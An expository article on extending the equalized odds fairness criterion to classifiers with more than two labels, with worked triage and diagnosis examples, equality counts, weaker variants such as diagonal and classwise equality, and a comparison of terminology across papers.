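# Equalized odds for classifiers with more than two labels: the same confusion matrix for every protected group

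## Classifiers, confusion matrices and the two-label criterion

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers. A classifier uses the available facts about a person to assign a label. For example, a bank's model might label a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay, and a hospital's system might label a patient as urgent or not. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group, where the groups are defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and worked it out mainly for yes/no labels. With three or more labels, the criterion requires every group to have the same full table of error rates.

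Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, is a useful example because both kinds of mistake do visible harm. Undertriage leaves a seriously ill patient waiting, while overtriage uses beds and staff on someone who could have waited. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, report that more than 70% of emergency departments in the United States use this index, in which a nurse assigns each patient one of five levels, with level I the most critical. In general practice, software increasingly does part of the sorting. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies that had tested such tools prospectively on real patients, and all the tools tested used fixed rules or decision trees. None of the four studies compared the tool's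 accuracy across social groups, although some had collected the data needed to do so.

A tool with two labels might sort patients into "urgent" and "can wait". Each patient has a *true label*, Y, the category the patient belongs in, and a *predicted label*, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), the category the tool assigns. By convention, Y = 1 means "urgent" and Y = 0 means "can wait". The true label is usually less certain than its name suggests. Sax and colleagues had to construct theirs afterwards from the care each patient turned out to need, such as a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, and a panel of physicians and nurses had to agree on what counted.

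The *protected attribute*, A, is the characteristic across which the tool should be fair, and people who share a value of A form a *protected group*. A can combine several attributes. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives each combination its own value, so race and sex together yield groups such as Black women and Asian men. The chapter adds that combining attributes this way does not by itself address the particular disadvantages that people in these groups face.

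Groups also differ, sometimes widely, in their *base rates*, the shares of the true labels within each group. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 160,016 visits to a Boston emergency department to predict admission to hospital. Of visits by White patients, 38.8% ended in admission, compared with 13.7% of visits by Black patients. These are base rates of a recorded outcome that depends on doctors' decisions, so the gap may reflect differences in illness, in what each group uses the emergency department for, or in how doctors treat patients.

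### From counts to rates

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the tool sorts 1,000 patients from one group, 200 of whom truly need urgent care.

| | Predicted urgent | Predicted can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly urgent** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Truly can wait** | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells form a *confusion matrix*. The 160 urgent patients whom the tool flags are true positives, and the 720 patients whom it correctly leaves to wait are true negatives. The 40 undertriaged patients are false negatives, and the 80 overtriaged patients are false positives. "Positive" refers only to the label numbered 1, which in loan default or criminal justice often marks an undesirable outcome. *Classification* notes that this is a frequent source of confusion.

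Raw counts aren't comparable between groups of different sizes, so each cell of the confusion matrix has to be divided by one of three possible totals.

| Divide each cell by | Urgent, flagged | Urgent, missed | Can wait, flagged | Can wait, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its true label's total (row) | 80% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| its prediction's total (column) | 67% | 5% | 33% | 95% |
| all patients | 16% | 4% | 8% | 72% |

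Dividing each entry in the confusion matrix by its row total shows an urgent patient how likely the tool is to flag them. Dividing by the column total shows the doctor who receives a flagged patient how likely the flag is to be correct. Dividing by the grand total shows a hospital manager the overall mix of cases.

The choice matters in real data. Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million emergency visits and measured how well levels I and II of the index identified patients who went on to need a critical intervention. Levels I and II included 65.9% of the patients who needed one, and 83.4% of those who did not had received a lower level. Yet only 3.3% of all patients placed in level I or II needed a critical intervention. That figure is low because fewer than one patient in a hundred needed one, as the published rates imply, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other patients produces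 far more false alarms than true cases.

Dividing by the grand total can also mislead in another way. One study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed has an undertriage rate of 17.2%, or 151 of all 877 assessments, urgent or not. A group with few urgent patients will look well served on that measure even if the tool undertriages most of them.

Equalized odds uses division by true label. From here on, the *group confusion matrix* means the table for one group with true labels as rows, predicted labels as columns, and every row summing to one. Its diagonal holds the *recalls*, the shares of people with a given true label who receive that label. In the example, these are 80% for "urgent" and 90% for "can wait". The *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also puts true labels in rows, but it returns raw counts unless the user picks one of the three divisions.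 Its documentation notes that other references may swap the axes.

### The criterion of 2016

The *true positive rate* is the share of truly urgent patients whom the tool flags, here 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share it flags of the patients who can wait, here 10%. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the other cell in its row, so with two labels these two rates determine the whole matrix.

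For two labels, Hardt and colleagues require both rates to be the same in every group. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The line with y = 1 equalizes true positive rates, and the line with y = 0 equalizes false positive rates. More generally, a predictor satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. Once a patient's true label is known, learning the patient's group doesn't help predict the tool's output. Predictions may still vary with the group overall, but only because the true labels vary. *Classification* calls this condition *separation*.

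The tool then sorts 1,000 patients from a second group, in which 500 are truly urgent. It flags 400 of the urgent patients and 50 of the 500 who can wait. The true positive rate is again 80% and the false positive rate again 10%, so the tool satisfies equalized odds across the two groups, even though their base rates are 20% and 50%.

Checking this required only each patient's true label, predicted label and group. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion "oblivious" because it ignores how the classifier works and which inputs it uses. An outsider can therefore audit a proprietary system without knowing how it works. However, the audit does not show why the rates differ or agree, and Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that neither passing nor failing conclusively proves whether a classifier is fair.

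Clinical researchers still use the criterion in this two-label form. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* compares true and false positive rates across groups of patients who take medication for opioid use disorder, and reports the larger of the two gaps.

### Why not simply equal shares?

When Hardt and colleagues wrote their paper, a common alternative was *demographic parity*, which requires the classifier to assign each label at the same rate in every group, whatever the true labels. A triage tool would have to flag the same percentage of Black and White patients. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity and credited both to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others.

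One flaw of demographic parity is that it permits careless treatment of a whole group. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could accept the qualified applicants from one group and "random individuals in another" (the conference version's wording), and the acceptance percentages would still match. This can happen without malice, since a model trained on little data from a group will tend to choose badly within it. Checking for equalized odds reveals the problem, because the true positive rate is lower in the neglected group.

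The other objection to demographic parity is that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the Boston data, a tool that predicted every admission correctly would predict admission for 38.8% of White patients' visits and 13.7% of Black patients' visits, which violates demographic parity. Lett and colleagues set demographic parity aside for this reason. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. But if the recorded admissions are themselves unjust, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly still satisfies equalized odds.

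A useless classifier can also satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction does so. For example, a tool that marks everybody urgent has true and false positive rates of 100% in every group. Equalized odds limits the differences between groups, but the designer still has to make the classifier useful.

Hardt and colleagues go further and say that equalized odds makes accuracy "equally high in all demographics". Taken literally, as the share of all patients who get the right label, this is wrong. In the invented example the tool is right about 880 of the 1,000 patients in the first group and 850 of the 1,000 in the second. With shared true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), the difference in accuracy between two groups works out as

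(difference in base rates) × (TPR + FPR − 1),

which here is 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.1 − 1) = −0.03. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or the two rates happen to sum to one, the same two special cases that *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) derives. What the criterion does equalize is accuracy among people with the same true label. That is enough for the point Hardt and colleagues wanted: a classifier cannot bury poor performance on a small group under good performance on a large one.

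Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black, to simulate a lender for whom a loan pays off only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers. With one cutoff for everybody, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under equalized odds, which the lender could achieve by adjusting its decisions after scoring, profit fell to 80.2% of the maximum, because the lender must then "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". Under demographic parity, it fell to 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues regard the loss under equalized odds as healthy because it falls on the lender, who can recover it by collecting better data on the groups that the scores predict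 badly. Lenders might plausibly respond this way, but the simulation does not test whether they would.

### Neighbouring criteria

Three other criteria often appear alongside equalized odds: demographic parity, equal opportunity and sufficiency. *Equal opportunity*, from the same 2016 paper, requires equal true positive rates across groups but lets false positive rates differ. It suits cases where one label is desirable, such as getting a loan, and in the credit simulation the lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under it. *Sufficiency* conditions on the prediction instead of the true label. It requires Y to be independent of A given Ŷ, so that a given prediction is equally reliable in every group. Lett and colleagues give the example that patients with a 90% risk score should be equally likely to be admitted whatever their group.

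The triage example separates all four.

| | First group | Second group | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 80% | 80% | yes |
| True and false positive rates (equalized odds) | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% | yes |
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 24% | 45% | no |
| Share of flagged patients truly urgent (sufficiency) | 67% | 89% | no |

These failures are not specific to the numbers chosen. For example, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that when base rates are unequal, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which means it flags urgent and non-urgent patients at the same rate.

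### How far the 2016 paper goes beyond two labels

The definition by conditional independence never mentions the number of labels or groups. Hardt and colleagues say so themselves: it applies to true labels and attributes "taking values in any space", multi-class and continuous ones included. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) spells out what this means for categories of any number,

Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) for every group a, true label y and predicted label ŷ.

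The 2016 paper's definition of equalized odds covers more than two labels, but the rest of the paper is narrower. It defines equal opportunity only for a yes/no prediction, and its correction method and theorems about optimal classifiers assume two labels throughout. It handles protected attributes with many values fairly well. Its credit study has four racial groups, and it states that the proof for correcting a yes/no classifier in two groups carries over directly to more.

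The paper also sets aside sampling error, on the grounds that with two labels and two groups, only eight numbers describe the joint distribution of prediction, group and true label, and a reasonably balanced sample is enough to estimate them very well. With the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index and four racial groups, there are 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 such numbers.

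## What it means for groups to share one confusion matrix

*Multiclass equalized odds* carries the 2016 definition over to k labels and m protected groups. A classifier satisfies it if, for every true label y and every predicted label z,

P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, A = a) is the same for all groups a.

Each of these probabilities is one cell of a group's confusion matrix, so the condition holds exactly when all m groups have identical matrices. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, stress that, for each true label, the groups must match in how often each wrong label is predicted as well as in accuracy.

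Some papers write the condition in a different but equivalent form. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group with the whole population instead of with the other groups. Among people with true label y, the population's rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of those people. If all groups have the same rate, the average equals that rate, and if every group matches the average, the groups match each other.

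An equivalent form of the condition is P(A = a | Y = y, Ŷ = z) = P(A = a | Y = y), which means that among people with the same true label, each group's share is the same whatever label the classifier predicts. If half of all heart attack patients are women, then women must also make up half of the heart attack patients the tool labels as having a stroke and half of those it labels as having an anxiety attack.

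This assumes that every group contains people with each true label. If a group has none with a given label, the corresponding row of its matrix is undefined. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) sets these undefined probabilities to zero, which doesn't affect its calculations because empty categories have zero weight in them. In the definition itself, skipping the row is safer, because a row of zeros could never match another group's defined row.

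### From two labels to three

With two labels, the condition reduces to the 2016 equalized odds criterion. Each row of a group's confusion matrix sums to one, so two of the four equations for a pair of groups are redundant. The remaining two require equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

With three labels, one cell no longer determines the rest of its row. A classifier that recognizes 80% of heart attacks in every group can still split the other 20% between the two wrong labels differently in each group. Sabato and colleagues give an example of why this split matters. A patient whose heart attack is mistaken for an anxiety attack may get no care at all, while one whose heart attack is mistaken for a stroke may only get the right care late.

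Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a diagnostic tool has the following rates for women and men.

| True label | Group | Predicted heart attack | Predicted stroke | Predicted anxiety attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Women | 80% | 4% | **16%** |
| Heart attack | Men | 80% | 16% | **4%** |
| Stroke | Women | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Stroke | Men | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Anxiety attack | Women | 6% | 4% | 90% |
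| Anxiety attack | Men | 6% | 4% | 90% |

The recalls are 80%, 85% and 90% for both women and men. An auditor who compares only recalls, a check called diagonal equality, would pass the tool. Comparing overall accuracy may not help either. If each group has 200 people with heart attacks, 100 with strokes and 700 with anxiety attacks, the tool correctly classifies 160 + 85 + 630 = 875 of the 1,000 people in each group.

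Multiclass equalized odds fails because two of the nine cells differ between women and men. The tool misclassifies 32 of the 200 women with heart attacks as having an anxiety attack, compared with 8 of the 200 men with heart attacks. It misses equally many heart attacks in each group, but the women's are mostly labeled anxiety attacks and the men's mostly strokes, so women receive most of the dangerous errors. Because each row sums to one, a difference in one cell always requires a difference in at least one other cell of the same row.

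Errors can also differ in direction. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, imagine a credit model that sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject. The model can misclassify a truly subprime applicant upward, into a better loan, or downward, into a rejection. In their example, it wrongly rejects 15% of the subprime applicants in one group and 45% in another. The two groups could still have equal recall for the subprime class. If the model correctly classified half of the subprime applicants in each group, it would classify 35% of them as prime in the first group and 5% in the second.

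With ordered labels, the size of an error also matters. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, consider a model that predicts how soon a person will commit another crime, with the labels one year, two years, three years and never. They regard a prediction of three years as much worse when the truth is one year than when it is two, and conclude that groups should have equal rates of each specific error. The example shows that adding all errors together loses something important. It less clearly shows that rates must be exactly equal in every cell, including cells for errors that hardly matter.

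### Counting the equalities

A k-by-k matrix has k² cells, but the last cell in each row follows from the others, which leaves k(k − 1) free cells. It makes no difference which cell in a row one leaves out. Grazioso and colleagues leave out the diagonal and prove that if groups agree on all the off-diagonal cells, they must agree on the recalls too, because each recall is one minus the errors in its row. Choosing one group as a reference and comparing the other m − 1 groups with it gives

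k(k − 1)(m − 1)

independent equalities, meaning that none of them follows from the rest.

| Labels (k) | Groups (m) | Independent equalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 6 | 100 |
| 5 | 51 | 1,000 |

The Emergency Severity Index has five labels, and an auditor comparing the 50 US states and the District of Columbia has 51 groups. The number of equalities grows in proportion to m − 1, where m is the number of groups, but roughly with the square of the number of labels. Going from five labels to ten raises the equalities for each pair of groups from 20 to 90.

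Other papers may report larger counts for the same criterion. Agarwal and colleagues list 2m equalities for two labels, where the formula gives 2(m − 1), because they compare every group with the population average. One comparison for each true label is redundant, because if all groups but one match the average, the last one must too. For five labels and 51 groups, comparing every cell of every group with the average gives 5 × 5 × 51 = 1,275 equations, of which 1,000 are independent.

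### Several attributes at once

To cover several protected attributes, Sabato and colleagues let A take every combination of the attributes' values (their Cartesian product). Grazioso and colleagues do the same in their software. In a widely used set of US census records, they combine sex with a two-way split by race to get four groups: White men (59.75% of the records), White women (26.27%), non-White men (7.76%) and non-White women (6.22%).

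Dentcheva and Tian warn that a classifier can look fair when attributes such as sex and race are checked separately and still be very unfair to people at their intersections. For example, suppose that equal numbers of White women, White men, Black women and Black men have heart attacks, and that the diagnostic tool mistakes the following shares of each group's heart attacks for anxiety attacks.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
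|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| **Black** | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| **Both races** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Heart attacks are dismissed as anxiety at the same rate for women and men, and at the same rate for White and Black patients. But the rate is four times as high for Black women and White men as for the other patients.

If White women, Black women, White men and Black men all have the same confusion matrix, then women and men also have the same matrix. The women's rates are weighted averages of the rates for White and Black women, and averaging identical numbers gives the same number whatever the weights. An auditor who has confirmed the criterion for the combined groups therefore doesn't need to check each attribute separately.

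Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, six racial groups and 51 jurisdictions make 612 groups, and with five labels the criterion requires 20 × 611 = 12,220 equalities. Many of these groups will be tiny. Before using an attribute such as age, the auditor must also decide where to divide it into bands.

### What a shared matrix does not imply

Groups that share a confusion matrix can still differ in overall accuracy, and by much more than the 3 percentage points in the first triage example. Suppose a triage tool correctly classifies 90% of urgent patients and 60% of patients who can wait, among both older and younger people. Urgent patients make up 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group. The tool produces these results for every 100 patients in each group.

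| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, flagged | 72 | 18 |
| Urgent, missed | 8 | 2 |
| Can wait, flagged | 8 | 32 |
| Can wait, not flagged | 12 | 48 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **84%** | **66%** |

The tool satisfies equalized odds perfectly, but it is wrong more often about young people because a larger share of them belong to the category it often misclassifies.

For any number of labels, a group's accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by the group's base rates:

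accuracy in group a = Σ P(Y = y | A = a) × (recall for y), summed over all labels y.

Groups that share a confusion matrix have the same recall for each label, so their accuracies can differ only through their base rates, which weight the recalls. Their accuracies are equal if the groups have the same base rates or if every label has the same recall. Otherwise they will usually differ, though never by more than the gap between the highest and lowest recall, which is 30 percentage points here.

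The raw shares in the table also differ between the groups, even though the rates are identical. Some authors use the term "confusion matrix" for raw shares, which can cause confusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, define "group-specific confusion matrices" whose cells are P(Y = i, Ŷ = j | A = a), the share of the whole group that has true label i and predicted label j. The cell for urgent patients whom the tool flags is 0.72 for the old and 0.18 for the young. If equalized odds required these tables to match, no classifier could meet it when base rates differ, because each row sums to a base rate, which the classifier cannot change. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide by the base rates when they write out the equalized odds constraint. Putzel and Lee's tables differ only in layout, with true labels in columns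 instead of rows, so their columns sum to one.

In general, neither equalized odds nor equal overall accuracy implies the other. Grazioso and colleagues call equalized odds "strictly stronger", but the triage tool above satisfies equalized odds and has unequal accuracy across groups. Their own example shows only that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equalized odds. They imagine two men and two women applying for loans, where one man and one woman would repay. A lender who approves both men and rejects both women is right half the time for each sex, but the true positive rate is 100% for men and zero for women. The men and women in this example have the same base rates, and under that condition equalized odds does guarantee equal accuracy.

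In practice, a classifier can have similar accuracy for two groups but very different confusion matrices. In one experiment, Grazioso and colleagues trained a model on census records to sort people into three classes based on income and education. Averaged over ten test splits, its accuracy for men and women differed by less than 4 percentage points, while the largest gap in any cell of the confusion matrices was 33 points.

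Claims that no fairness criterion could be stricter need similar caution. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of software that reads emotions from faces, describes identical confusion matrices as the most restrictive notion possible in its setting. This is correct for requirements that compare groups only through the rows of their matrices, since identical matrices satisfy all of these automatically. But a classifier with identical group matrices can still violate requirements that also depend on base rates, such as demographic parity and sufficiency.

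### Who generalized the criterion

The definition of equalized odds that Hardt and colleagues gave in 2016 already covered any number of labels, although several papers present the multiclass version as an extension. Early users read it as general. Agarwal and colleagues wrote the equation for every group, true label and prediction in 2018, although they then worked only with two labels. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) introduced a training method for the criterion that works unchanged when the prediction or the protected attribute is continuous.

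Equalized odds, defined as conditional independence, applies to more than two labels without any choice about how to extend it. People probably think somebody still had to generalize it because the two-label equations are better known than the definition, and those equations can be extended in more than one way. They mention only the prediction Ŷ = 1, so a literal extension to k labels would make people with the same true label equally likely to receive label 1 in every group, but would ignore all other predictions. Sabato and colleagues considered this version in a 2022 preprint and rejected it because it gives label 1 a special status. With two labels, the choice of label 1 is arbitrary because equality for one label implies equality for the other. Dentcheva and Tian also note that "true positive" and "false positive" lose their meaning when there are many labels.

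In January 2022, Putzel and Lee explicitly stated the many-label version as the requirement that every group have the same confusion matrix. They named it "term-by-term multiclass equality of odds", called it a "straightforward extension" of the 2016 criterion, and gave a procedure for adjusting an already trained classifier to satisfy it. In June 2022, *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* used the conditional independence form for prediction with many labels, and noted that with two labels it means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

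When Sabato and colleagues proposed the same definition in their preprint, they knew of no predecessor. In their 2025 version, they credit both of these 2022 papers and adopt the "term-by-term" name, but still describe the original criterion as a definition for binary classification. Grazioso and colleagues trace the general form back to 2016, which is the better reading of the original text. The papers from 2022 added the explicit matrix form, methods for more than two labels, and, in the preprint, an argument for comparing every cell.

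## Weaker versions and one-label-at-a-time checks

Many papers require less than a match in every cell. *MIFair* (2026), a framework that measures unfairness with information theory, mentions that criteria like equalized odds can be extended beyond two labels either by focusing on one particular label or by requiring the whole distribution over labels to match. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the extension an open challenge, with "no universally accepted definition of the loss function". The 2016 definition already defines perfect compliance, but people disagree about which departures from it matter, and each weaker version counts a different set of them.

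The earlier diagnostic tool, which misdiagnoses 16% of women's heart attacks as anxiety attacks but only 4% of men's, is a convenient test case. The table uses the same confusion matrices and group sizes as before.

| Requirement | What must match across groups | Result for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Multiclass equalized odds | every cell | fails (16% against 4%) |
| Diagonal equality | the recall for each label | passes |
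| Equal misclassification per true label | the total error rate in each row | passes |
| Merged labels, with "stroke" and "anxiety" as one mistake for heart attack patients | heart attack row: 80% and 20% | passes |
| Merged labels, with "heart attack" and "stroke" as one outcome for heart attack patients | heart attack row: share sent to emergency care | fails (84% against 96%) |
| Classwise equality | each label's recall and its false positive rate against all other labels | fails ("anxiety": 12.3% against 4.3%) |

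### Equal recalls

*Diagonal equality* requires P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) to be the same in all groups for each true label y. On a five-level triage scale this means 5 equalities for each pair of groups instead of 20.

Putzel and Lee recommend diagonal equality for a college that has already decided to admit an applicant and now has to choose between an honors place, a place with a scholarship and an ordinary place. All three outcomes are favorable, so they think it may be enough that the applicants who merit each offer receive it equally often in every group. This only partly works. Suppose the college misjudges 20% of the applicants who merit a scholarship in each group, but gives the misjudged applicants honors places in one group and ordinary places in the other. Diagonal equality holds, but the second group does worse. Diagonal equality is safer when every mistake does the same harm. For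 example, if software forwards letters to city departments and any misdirected letter arrives two days late, it makes little difference which wrong department received it.

Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, list a criterion from earlier work that equalizes the total misclassification rate for each true label, P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, A = a), across groups. Each of these rates is one minus a recall, so the criterion is equivalent to diagonal equality. Rouzot and colleagues notice this and drop the criterion.

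They also let the designer apply a criterion only to "sensitive labels", those with a large effect on people's lives, because unnecessary constraints can make a classifier perform worse. One of their models sorts customers into four categories, and only category A is a sensitive label. Its recall for A differs between women and men by 0.6 percentage points, but its recalls for the other three categories were not constrained. Limiting the criterion this way seems reasonable if the designer can defend the list of sensitive labels, but it would not help with the diagnostic tool, whose recalls already match for every label.

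With two labels, diagonal equality isn't weaker than equalized odds at all, because the two recalls determine the whole matrix.

Requiring only the error rates to match across groups is equivalent to the full criterion, because matching error rates force matching recalls. Grazioso and colleagues prove this equivalence, but they still list the condition, which they call *off-diagonal equality*, as a relaxation.

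Grazioso and colleagues keep off-diagonal equality as a separate category because classifiers rarely satisfy it exactly, and an auditor may want to look at the errors alone. Small gaps in the error rates can still add up to a large gap in recall. Suppose there are five labels, and one group's rate is 5 percentage points higher in each of the four wrong cells of a row. That group's recall for the row's label is then 20 points lower, but an auditor who looks only at the off-diagonal cells will report a largest gap of 5 points.

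### Merging labels whose confusion is harmless

A designer can require more than equal recall across groups, but less than equality in every cell of the confusion matrix, by treating some mistakes as the same. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, give the example of a classifier that predicts how people will vote. If two parties are similar, it may not matter for fairness which of the two the classifier wrongly predicts.

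Formally, the designer picks a function f_y for each true label y, which sends predicted labels that count as equivalent to the same value. The requirement is then that

P(f_y(Ŷ) = v | Y = y, A = a) is the same for all groups a, for every true label y and every merged value v.

This means adding up the equivalent cells in each row and comparing the sums across groups. If the designer merges nothing, the requirement is full multiclass equalized odds. Merging all the wrong labels in each row gives diagonal equality. Merging can only relax the criterion, because if all the cells match, so do their sums.

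Whether a classifier passes can depend entirely on which labels are merged. If the hospital treats "stroke" and "anxiety attack" as the same mistake for a heart attack patient, the diagnostic tool passes. If it treats "heart attack" and "stroke" as the same outcome, since both lead to emergency care, the tool fails because 84% of women with heart attacks get emergency care, compared with 96% of men. The second merger is much closer to what is at stake for patients. But a hospital that wanted a good result could choose the first, so it should probably commit to a merger before it sees any error rates.

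These functions merge predicted labels within a row and leave the true labels separate. If an auditor also merges true labels, as one-versus-rest checks do, rows of the matrix get averaged together, and the average depends on how common each true label is in the group.

### One label at a time

Putzel and Lee's *classwise* version of equalized odds requires equal recalls and, in addition, that for each label c

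P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c, A = a) is the same for all groups a.

They call this the false detection rate. It is the false positive rate of a yes/no test for "c or not c", with all the other true labels merged. (The main text of their paper has a different formula, which conditions on the prediction being wrong. Their method relies on the formula above, which comes from their appendix, and Rouzot and colleagues use it too.)

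The classwise version makes sense if people mainly care about being wrongly put in a category, and less about which category they belonged in. For example, if a tax office sorts returns into correct, mistaken and fraudulent, anyone whose return is wrongly labeled fraudulent faces the same investigation, whether the return was correct or mistaken.

Rouzot and colleagues count k² constraints for the cell-by-cell version and 2k for the classwise version. Some of the k² are redundant, so the real reduction is smaller than the difference between those counts. With five labels, each pair of groups needs 20 independent equalities cell by cell and about 10 classwise. With three labels, both versions need about 6.

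Putzel and Lee point out that a classifier can satisfy the classwise version by trading one kind of error for another. Suppose each group has 100 people with each condition, and a second diagnostic tool has 80% recall for all three conditions. It makes the following errors.

| True label | Errors among women | Errors among men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 16 anxiety, 4 stroke | 4 anxiety, 16 stroke |
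| Stroke | 16 heart attack, 4 anxiety | 4 heart attack, 16 anxiety |
| Anxiety attack | 16 stroke, 4 heart attack | 4 stroke, 16 heart attack |

In both groups, the tool wrongly gives each label to 20 of the 200 people who don't have that condition. Recall and false positive rates for every label are the same in both groups, so the tool satisfies the classwise version. But it mislabels heart attacks as anxiety four times as often in women as in men.

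### Why a shared matrix can fail a one-versus-rest check

One might expect the classwise version to be strictly weaker than the cell-by-cell version, so that any classifier with identical group matrices would satisfy it. This is false. For any label c,

P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c, A = a) = Σ w(y, a) × P(Ŷ = c | Y = y, A = a), summed over all labels y other than c,

where w(y, a) = P(Y = y | A = a) / (1 − P(Y = c | A = a)) is the share of label y among the people in group a who don't have label c. Groups that share a confusion matrix have the same P(Ŷ = c | Y = y, A = a) for every y, but the weights come from the base rates, which can differ.

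Suppose in every group a classifier mistakes label 2 for label 1 at a rate of 0.3, and label 3 for label 1 at a rate of 0.1. Two groups have the following base rates.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | False positive rate for label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = **0.25** |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) / 0.8 = **0.15** |

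A one-versus-rest check on label 1 shows a gap of 10 percentage points in false positive rates, even though the classifier treats people with the same true label identically. Group A's rate is higher only because more of its members have label 2, which is easier to confuse with label 1. The gap disappears if the groups have the same mix of other labels, or if the classifier mistakes all other labels for label 1 at the same rate. The problem can't arise with only two labels, because there is only one other label and so nothing to average.

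So neither version implies the other. When base rates differ, the classwise version also imposes a restriction that the cell-by-cell version lacks. A group's errors come to the same total whether one counts them by true label or by predicted label. If all groups have the same recalls and false positive rates, it follows that

Σ P(Y = c | A = a) × (recall for c − false positive rate for c), summed over all labels c,

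must also be the same in every group. A classifier whose recalls exceed its false positive rates by different amounts for different labels will usually violate this. The restriction applies in full however small the difference in base rates is, and further groups with different base rates can add further restrictions.

This may help explain an odd result in Putzel and Lee's simulations. They generated 117 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 people, three labels and two or three groups, and adjusted a biased classifier's predictions on each to meet various criteria. With three groups, the loss in accuracy, relative to the original accuracy, was about 8 percentage points larger under the classwise version than under the cell-by-cell version (95% confidence interval 5 to 11). With two groups, the estimated difference was 2 points, and the interval included zero. Average recall did not clearly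 differ between the two versions in either setting.

The result is odd because Putzel and Lee gave all groups the same mix of true labels. If the mixes were exactly equal, any classifier that met the cell-by-cell version would also meet the classwise one, so the best classwise solution would score at least as well on whatever the adjustment maximized. But in samples of 1,000 people, the mixes may have differed slightly by chance, which would be enough to make the extra restriction apply. Another possible explanation is that half of the adjustments maximized average recall rather than overall accuracy. The simulations don't distinguish between these explanations, and they are weak evidence of how much either version reduces performance on real data.

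### Conflicting names

Different papers use the same names for different requirements. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* uses "equalized odds" for the full criterion, while Rouzot and colleagues use "multi-class equalized odds" for the classwise version. Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification*, a documentation page for fairness measures in a software library, describes "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity" as comparing whole confusion matrices, but the formula printed underneath contains only true positive rates.

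*Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) extends fairness measures to many labels and groups to assess neural networks that model users. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the paper presents equal recalls as an extension of both equalized odds and equal opportunity. They object that equal recalls leave most of the confusion matrix unconstrained.

| What must match | Names |
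|---|---|
| Every cell | equalized odds (*Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, Grazioso and colleagues); term-by-term equality of odds (Putzel and Lee); multiclass equality of opportunity (Holistic AI) |
| Recalls | diagonal equality (Grazioso and colleagues); multiclass equality of opportunity (Putzel and Lee); multiclass true positive difference (Holistic AI); equalized odds (Purificato and colleagues) |
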